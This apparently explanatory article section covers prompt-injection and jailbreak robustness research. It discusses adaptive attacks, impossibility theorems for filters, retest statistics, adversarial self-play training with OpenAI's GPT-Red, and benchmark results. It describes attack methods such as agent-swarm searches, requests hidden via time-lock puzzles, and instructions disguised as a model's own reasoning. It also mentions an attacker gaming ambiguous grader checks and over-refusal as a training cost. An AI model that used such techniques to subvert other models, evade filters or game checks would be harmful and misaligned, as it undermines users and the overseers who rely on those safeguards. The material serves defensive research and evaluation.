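*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) later also found that adaptive attacks succeeded more often than static ones. With Qwen3 4B, the strongest static attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, while the strongest adaptive attack succeeded 41.8% of the time. With Llama 3.1 8B, the difference was 11.5 percentage points. PIGuard, MELON and Meta-SecAlign again did well on static tests, but adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time. This is well below the rates in the earlier study, so a failure rate from an adaptive test still depends on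 the attack and the target model.

According to one explanation in the same work, training on attacks tends to fail when the examples cover too few strategies. This fits the results of rapid response, which was very effective when the training examples covered every strategy in the test.

By autumn 2026, the best models had also become resistant to attacks people had written for other models. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks from a public Gray Swan competition succeeded less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. Siren, an open-source adaptive attack, also had a very low success rate, even on older models.

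Kurakin and colleagues then built a stronger search. Teams of agents propose injected texts, see how the target responds, share notes and look at each other's best attempts. The system also saves successful strategies for later searches. They tested it on 100 simulated tasks in which the injected text had to make the target call an unrelated tool with the right details. Every target model was vulnerable, including some that had seemed robust in earlier tests. The targets were significantly less resistant to a more capable attacker.

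The unrelated tool calls were mostly harmless, such as logging a health measurement during a task about booking a tutor. Using harmless calls tests whether a model can ignore injected instructions separately from whether it can recognise danger, but these attacks are probably easier than ones with an obviously harmful goal. The researchers also switched off the protections that Google runs outside the Gemini models. The results therefore show that the models' own resistance to injection is incomplete, but don't measure how often attacks on Google's products would succeed.

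### Proofs that some failures must remain

Two theoretical results appear to show that patching can never be enough. Both are correct under their assumptions, but those assumptions matter.

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove a version of the conjecture that training which weakens a behaviour without removing it leaves a model open to adversarial prompts. They treat the model as a mixture of two text generators:

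P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊.

The generator P₋ behaves badly and the generator P₊ behaves well. The weight α is P₋'s share before the model reads any prompt, and safety training can make it very small. The proof assumes that P₋ behaves badly after every prompt. It also assumes that the two generators are different enough so that each sentence P₋ writes raises the log-odds that the text came from P₋ by at least β on average.

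An attacker can then prompt the model with sentences of the kind P₋ would write. Each one makes the model more likely to continue as P₋. A prompt of

(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

sentences is enough to bring the model's average behaviour within ε of the limit that defines P₋'s bad behaviour.

Suppose log(1/α) = 20, so the bad generator starts with a weight of about one in 500 million, and β = 5. Four sentences make the two generators about equally likely, and the formula gives 5.2 sentences for ε = 0.01. If a patch makes α another thousand times smaller, the attacker needs only 1.4 more sentences. These values are within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues estimated for Llama models and behaviours such as agreeableness.

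Researchers trained a copy of Llama 2 13B to behave badly and used its sentences as prompts for the original model. The original began to behave badly after about three sentences, close to the theoretical estimate. This supports the proposed mechanism, but the copy was only a stand-in for the badly behaved component, P₋, because nobody knows how to extract such a component from a real model. A real model also may not contain a component that stays bad whatever the prompt. If a patch removed the component completely, its weight, α, would be zero and the theorem wouldn't apply.

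The theorem gives the length of a successful prompt but not the difficulty of finding it. An attacker who can sample from P₋ gets the prompt with almost no effort. For an attacker who has to search, each extra token multiplies the number of possible prompts by the vocabulary size, so a slightly longer prompt could be far harder to find. The theorem also doesn't rule out defenses that limit prompt length or filter the model's replies.

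Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, for some language models, no filter can distinguish harmful prompts from innocent ones if it runs much faster than the model. The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but slow to solve.

A standard puzzle asks for r^(2^t) modulo n, where n is the product of two secret primes. Someone who doesn't know the primes is thought to need t squarings, one after another, but the creator can use the primes to take a shortcut. With n = 7 × 11 = 77, r = 2 and t = 10, a solver has to square ten times, while the creator can reduce the exponent modulo 6 × 10 = 60. Since 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4, the answer is 2⁴ = 16. The shortcut saves an enormous amount of work when the primes and t are large.

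In the proof, the attacker encrypts a harmful request using the answer to a puzzle as the key, then hides the puzzle and the encrypted request in the word choices of an ordinary-looking text. The target model has time to solve the puzzle and read the request, but a faster filter doesn't, and it can't distinguish the text from innocent text.

Ball and colleagues design the target model in this proof to solve hidden puzzles and obey the result, and they acknowledge that its behaviour may be contrived. The theorem rules out a guarantee that a weak filter can protect every model, but it doesn't show that a particular deployed model has such prompts or that a search could find them. Real filters are often much smaller than the models they guard, so the assumption about speed is realistic.

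A second theorem covers filters that check the model's replies. It shows that harmful replies can be indistinguishable from safe ones, even to a filter that runs for longer than the model, if the harm is hard enough to recognise. Ball and colleagues point out that an output filter is trivial to build if harm is easy to recognise.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence configurations against an attacker model that developed new strategies over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked secrets. Ordinary code that checked each reply before delivery let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. A program can compare a reply with a known secret, but it has no such simple rule for deciding whether medical or chemical advice is dangerous.

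### Reading a retest

After a patch, a tester may run 300 independent attempts and find no failures. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01.

The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true success rate of this search is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives approximately this upper bound.

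A success rate below 1% can still be a serious problem. If the true rate is 0.5%, there is a 22% chance that all 300 attempts fail, but an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

The bound also depends on what counts as an independent attempt. An attempt should be a complete search with a fresh starting point. Three hundred queries in one run of greedy coordinate gradient are not 300 attempts, because each query builds on earlier ones and the whole run may be stuck. If the tester runs ten searches on each of 30 requests, and searches on the same request tend to have the same result, the evidence is closer to 30 attempts than 300, and the bound rises to almost 10%. The bound also rises when the judge misses failures. With a judge that misses 47% of real jailbreaks, as Llama Guard did in the PAIR experiments, a bound of 1% on detected failures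 becomes about 1.9% on real ones.

A measured success rate, even 0%, applies only to the search that produced it. Nasr and colleagues measured a 0% success rate for the fixed attack over 80 test cases on GPT-5 Mini without any added defence, and the formula gives an upper bound of 3.7%. That bound may well be right for the fixed attack, but evolutionary search succeeded 75% of the time on the same model, which more tests with the fixed attack would not have revealed.

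A retest can separate these possibilities if the tester runs it in stages:

1. Send the original inputs again. If any still work, the patch has failed at the one thing it was supposed to guarantee.
2. Send inputs that the same search found earlier but that the developer left out of the patch. These give the static rate.
3. Run the search again on the patched model, with a fresh start and the original budget. Run it on the unpatched model too, because a search that now fails on both has probably stopped working.
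4. Run a different kind of search, and give it a full description of the patch. If the patch was a filter, the search should use the filter's decisions in its score.
5. Send ordinary requests, including harmless ones on sensitive topics, to measure what the patch costs users.

If attacks fail in the second stage but succeed in the third, the patch has blocked familiar inputs without stopping the search that produced them. If they fail in the third but succeed in the fourth, the patch works against one search method but not another. In both cases, the tester should compare queries per successful attack before and after the patch, since a large increase is a benefit even when some attacks still work.

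The best result a patch can get is that the attack fails at every stage, but how much this shows depends on how hard the tester tried. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a demanding test for defences that control an agent's actions from outside the model. The attacker knows the rules, optimises text against the deployed defence, and tries to persuade the people who approve the agent's actions. The tester records how often the defence requests approval, because users who receive too many requests may stop reading them. An attack success rate near zero under these conditions would be good evidence that such defences are stronger than filters and safety training, although a better attack could still overturn that conclusion.

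## Training against a search that keeps running

Retesting a patched model often reveals new failures that need another patch. Adversarial training automates this cycle by running a search against the model throughout training and updating the model on whatever the search currently finds.

### The min-max objective

Let θ be the model's weights, c a task, A(c) the inputs an attacker could use in that task, and S_θ(c, x) the failure score of input x. The aim is to find

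min over θ of E_c [ max over x in A(c) of S_θ(c, x) ].

The inner search looks for the worst input for the current weights. The outer training then changes the weights to lower that input's score, and the search starts again.

Suppose a model has three weaknesses that let an attacker succeed 90%, 60% and 30% of the time. If training fixes the first, the worst case drops to 60%, and the search has to move on to the second. If the search finds only the third, training can remove it completely, but the worst case stays at 90%. So the inner search has to keep finding some of the worst failures as the model changes, though it doesn't need to find the exact maximum.

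The search also has to be fast. Greedy coordinate gradient takes about 20 minutes per run on a 7B model, so finding one new suffix for each of 2,000 training updates would take 28 days on a single graphics card.

In 2017, Madry and colleagues made this approach work for small image classifiers. The attacker could change each pixel only slightly, and a few gradient steps usually found a change nearly as harmful as the worst possible one. The protection still mostly covered the kind of change used in training, and the classifiers made more mistakes on ordinary images. With text, the set of possible attacks has no clear boundary and the search is much less reliable.

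R2D2, which Mazeika and colleagues released with HarmBench in 2024, was an early version for language models. It saves time by keeping a pool of suffixes and improving them with a few steps of greedy coordinate gradient between updates, instead of starting each search from scratch. The resulting model resisted that algorithm well, but A(c) in effect contained only the suffixes that the algorithm could find. Other searches and past-tense requests later broke the model, with success rates of up to 100%.

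### GPT-Red's training loop

OpenAI's GPT-Red, from July 2026, replaces the token search with an attacker model that learns. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe training it by self-play, in which an attacker and several target models, called defenders, train against each other. Most of the attacks are prompt injections. OpenAI also counts "direct" injections, in which a user's message tries to override the developer's instructions. One round works like this:

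1. Choose a task, a defender, a goal for the attacker and the place where the attack will go, such as one search result or the body of one email.
2. Show the attacker what it needs to know, usually the user's latest message and the original text at that place.
3. Let the attacker test drafts on the defender and submit one final attack. The test conversations aren't used for training.
4. Check that the attack follows the rules. An invalid attack gets a reward of 0.
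5. Insert the attack and let the defender continue its task from there.
6. Score both models and update both with reinforcement learning.

The tasks come from OpenAI's ordinary training environments, including web browsing, email, coding and using a computer through screenshots. Converting existing tasks gives the attacker realistic settings, and the range of settings can grow with the defender's abilities.

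The attacker's and defender's rewards usually aren't opposites. Suppose the user wants a summary of a page about kettles, and the attacker wants the reply to contain "Purple kettles sing". If the defender writes a normal summary, it is rewarded and the attacker isn't. If it notices the attack and refuses to continue, neither is rewarded. The defender therefore can't do well just by refusing whenever something looks suspicious.

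### Querying the defender

The attacker writes its draft to a file and passes the file to a tool that inserts the draft and runs the defender. The tool returns what the defender did, often with token probabilities and comments from judge models. The attacker can also write programs that test many variations at once.

Wallace and colleagues tested this tool with an attacker not trained for the task. They compared a version that made N queries in sequence, and could learn from each result, with one that made N independent attempts. The sequential version broke more of the defender's instructions, and its lead grew as N increased.

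PAIR, by contrast, seemed to work best with many short streams. GPT-Red's attacker is a much more capable model and can keep its work in files, so it may make better use of a long history. The two experiments differ in too many ways to tell whether the model's capability or its use of files matters more.

### Keeping the attacks valid and varied

An attacker that can edit part of the defender's environment can cheat in many ways, such as by changing a tool result that no outsider could reach. GPT-Red can change only one tool response or a few unprivileged files, and both programs and language models check its submissions. For jailbreaks, the checks also reject attacks that don't look like a plausible conversation and attacks that already contain the forbidden content and only ask for a translation.

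One trick that still worked was to ask for a reply in Chinese when the developer's instructions banned Unicode symbols. The defender's answer was reasonable, but the program that checked it counted a violation. Wallace and colleagues say that their attackers commonly exploit ambiguous cases like this. Such cases inflate the attack success rate and can also teach the defender to avoid harmless behaviour.

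In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training against many defenders with different strengths pushed it to find weaknesses specific to each one. In one run against nine frozen defenders, the researchers tested the attacks found against each defender on the other eight. Many didn't transfer well, which suggests that the attacker had adapted to individual models. This limited transfer is useful because a single attack that worked on every defender would have given them all the same training signal.

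Self-play can also cycle. The defender learns to resist a new attack but forgets how to resist an old one, the attacker returns to the old one, and neither improves overall. Wallace and colleagues checked for this by running attackers from each stage of training against defenders from every stage. Later attackers almost always did better against every defender. An attacker trained against a fixed model did well against that model but worse against others.

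GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5 and trained on all these environments against defenders up to and including GPT-5.5. The total compute was similar to what OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on a recent production model, which makes this the largest published safety training run.

### How strong the attacker became

The main comparison with people uses scenarios from a large public prompt injection competition (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). None of the scenarios appeared in GPT-Red's training. GPT-Red found a working attack against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026). In the earlier study by Nasr and colleagues, people as a group had beaten the automated search.

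Part of this lead comes from access to the defender. Without special training, GPT-5.5 roughly matched the human testers when it wrote a single attack, and did much better when it could use the query tool. GPT-Red beat GPT-5.5 with the same number of tool calls, which is the clearest evidence that the training itself helped. Wallace and colleagues point out that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would never consider.

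A second test used ten tasks in which the attacker had to get a coding agent to leak data. GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept solving harder ones. Each attacker ran three times, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but ten tasks are a small sample.

GPT-Red also attacked a real vending machine in OpenAI's office, run by an AI agent that sets prices and orders stock. GPT-Red practised on a simulation, then got the real agent to sell an expensive item for $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. The attack worked even though GPT-Red knew the real system only from a description and a close copy. A real attacker might not have such a copy.

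### Results for GPT-5.6

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. These are the main results:

| Test | Attacks that GPT-5.6 resisted |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections | 99.95% |
| Attacks people wrote in the 2025 competition | 100% |
| GPT-Red attacking the competition scenarios | More than 96% |
| Attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning | 95.9% |
| Held-out strong attacks, datasets and domains | More than 50%, up to 89% |

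The attacks in the fourth row disguise an instruction as the defender's own chain of thought, so that the defender treats it as something it has already decided. GPT-5.1 resisted only 5.2% of them. An early version of GPT-Red discovered this type of attack, and OpenAI used GPT-Red's predecessors to train several models between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6. The 95.9% is therefore a static rate on a type of attack the developers already knew, and the human-written attacks are static too.

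GPT-5.6 differs from GPT-5.1 in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of GPT-Red. A smaller controlled experiment by Wallace and colleagues is better evidence. They trained copies of a small GPT-5 model against three kinds of attacker: a prompted model, a prompted model with the query tool, and a self-play attacker. The copy trained against the self-play attacker improved fastest on held-out tests and ended up the most robust.

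For the bottom row of the table, OpenAI tried each of GPT-Red's attacks on a defender several times, put the weaker half into GPT-5.6's training and kept the stronger half for testing. The more usual random split would have left near copies of many test attacks in the training data, so the model could have scored well by memorising them. With this split, it has to generalise from weak attacks to strong ones. OpenAI also held out one dataset from each domain and left out coding agents entirely.

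The design gives up some robustness for a better measurement, because the min-max objective requires training on the worst inputs and OpenAI left those out. The training and held-out attacks also come from the same attacker, so a strong held-out attack may use a familiar idea with better wording. The held-out coding domain is a harder test of new situations, but it doesn't test a new attacker.

GPT-5.6's training also differed from the objective in that it used attacks from a GPT-Red that had already finished training, whereas the defenders in self-play changed while GPT-Red was learning. If OpenAI didn't generate new attacks as GPT-5.6 improved, this training resembled a very large patch, and the min-max loop ran only from one release to the next. Results against GPT-Red would then partly measure how well GPT-5.6 had learned to handle one attacker. A stricter test would train a new attacker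 against the finished GPT-5.6, since GPT-Red had trained only against older models.

### Tests by other attackers

The security firm Gray Swan collects successful injections from its public competitions and runs them on new models. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports on one such test, which Anthropic published with its Claude Opus 5 model, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) lists the results for other companies. OpenAI published its own Gray Swan results in September, in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The table shows the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds:

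| Model | Published by Anthropic | Published by OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 8.5% |

Sol is the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models; Terra and Luna are cheaper versions. The two figures for Sol probably differ because the tests used different sets of attacks, so only comparisons within a column mean much.

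A single attempt on Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time in Anthropic's figures, close to the rate of just under 4% that OpenAI measured with GPT-Red. But in OpenAI's exercise, each release since GPT-5.3 was harder to attack than the last, while in Anthropic's figures Sol was hardly more resistant to attack than GPT-5.5.

One explanation is that training against GPT-Red mainly taught Sol to resist GPT-Red. Another is that GPT-5.5 had already gained most of the benefit on ordinary human attacks, because earlier versions of GPT-Red had helped train it. The published figures are consistent with both explanations. Anthropic is also a competitor and has an interest in the result, although OpenAI's figure for Sol is higher.

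The smaller models' results show more clearly that internal tests can mislead. On one injection test in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), Luna resisted 89.7% of attacks and Sol resisted 91.0%, but on the Gray Swan attacks Luna failed more than twice as often as Sol. The human-written attacks from 2025 would have been equally misleading, since GPT-5.6 resisted all of them but remained vulnerable to attacks collected in early 2026.

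OpenAI continued the same training with GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Resistance to GPT-Red's indirect injections rose from Sol's 96.23% to 99.79%, and this time results on the outside test also improved a lot. The outside results are the best evidence so far that the approach helps against attackers other than GPT-Red. But OpenAI ran that test with Astra's safeguards enabled, and Astra is generally more capable, so adversarial training may not account for the whole gain. The Gray Swan attacks were also fixed in advance, and an attack that adapts to Astra would probably do better.

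Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red had trained less on image-based attacks, multi-turn conversations and requests for forbidden content. In OpenAI's test of multi-turn jailbreaks, where training was lighter, GPT-5.6 Sol was about as robust as GPT-5.5. OpenAI calls these results directional because it was still changing the test, but they don't show that resistance to injections carried over to jailbreaks.

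For Astra, OpenAI added robustness training against jailbreaks and tested it with attackers that had supplied no training data. Such an attacker produced half the prompts in the fixed jailbreak tests and all the multi-turn conversations. OpenAI reports clear gains over earlier models on both. Holding out a whole attacker is a better test than holding out some of its attacks, but the same company built the training and test attackers, so they may miss the same weaknesses.

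### Self-play with smaller models

Self-play doesn't require a large company's resources. In an earlier system from *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), the attacker rewrites a harmful request to get past the defender. To keep the attacker from drifting away from its goal, the rewritten request must stay on topic and a safety classifier must still recognise it as harmful.

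*TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also trains the judge. The attacker, defender and judge take turns learning, starting from 200 HarmBench requests and nine ways of disguising them. The attacker loses reward when its prompts resemble its earlier successful ones, and it has to attack models from other families too. Several safety models vote on the labels that train the judge, which makes it harder for the attacker and defender to exploit one model's errors.

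Over ten rounds, the attack success rate on the 14B defender fell from 31.5% to 4.6% on one public benchmark and from 13.9% to 4.4% on another. Over sixteen rounds, a 14B attacker's success rate on an ordinary Qwen3 8B model rose from 22% to 68%. Both sides improved, but the defender's results come from standard benchmarks, not from a new search against it.

### The cost in refused requests

The objective at the start of this section has an obvious flaw. A model that refuses everything never complies with an attack, so it gets a perfect score. Developers therefore need a second term:

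min over θ of { E_c [ max over x in A(c) of S_θ(c, x) ] + λ × E_u [ F_θ(u) ] }.

Here u is a legitimate request, F_θ(u) is 1 if the model wrongly refuses it or fails to carry it out, and λ sets how much these errors matter compared with resisting attacks.

GPT-Red's training includes a version of this term for injections, because the defender has to finish its task. *TriPlay-RL* builds it into the defender's reward, which is −1 for an unsafe reply, 0 for a plain refusal and 1 for a safe and helpful reply. Suppose a helpful reply would turn out to be safe with probability p. Its expected reward is

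p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1,

so trying to help beats refusing whenever p is above one half. This prevents needless refusals, but a 40% chance of an unsafe reply would be far too high for a dangerous subject. With a penalty of −9, the model would have to be at least 90% sure.

The defenders in *TriPlay-RL* kept nearly all their ability in mathematics, coding and following instructions. This doesn't rule out over-refusal, because mathematics tests rarely include sensitive requests. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6's normal capabilities were unaffected and that it also ran tests for over-refusal, but its announcement gives no figures for them. For Astra, OpenAI plotted safe handling of harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones, and Astra did better on both than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. Such a plot is more informative than either measure alone, because a developer can improve one by sacrificing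 the other.

Filters around the model can add refusals. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, and that they can hinder harmless users. A tester should therefore measure refusals for both the model alone and the complete product.

A good test set needs at least three kinds of legitimate request. Ordinary tasks show whether training damaged the model in general. Harmless questions on sensitive subjects, such as the history of chemical weapons, show whether the model now refuses based on topic. For injections, the most revealing requests involve documents with instructions the model should follow, as when a user asks an agent to fill in a form according to the notes at the top. A model that has learned to ignore every instruction in a document would resist all injections but fail this task.

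The tester should send the same requests to the model before and after training and have people read the replies, since a model can fail to help without refusing. Detecting a small change takes many requests. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise in refusals from 2% to 3%, a tester needs about 3,800 requests for each version if the two sets are independent, or fewer if both versions get the same requests.

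Even a one-point rise in wrongful refusals can matter, because attacks are rare. Suppose one document in 10,000 contains an injection, and training cuts the attack success rate from 20% to 4% but makes the agent wrongly refuse another 1% of tasks. For every 10,000 documents, training prevents 0.16 successful attacks and causes 100 wrongful refusals, or 625 for each attack prevented. That trade would be worthwhile for an agent that can move money, but not for one that only summarises web pages.
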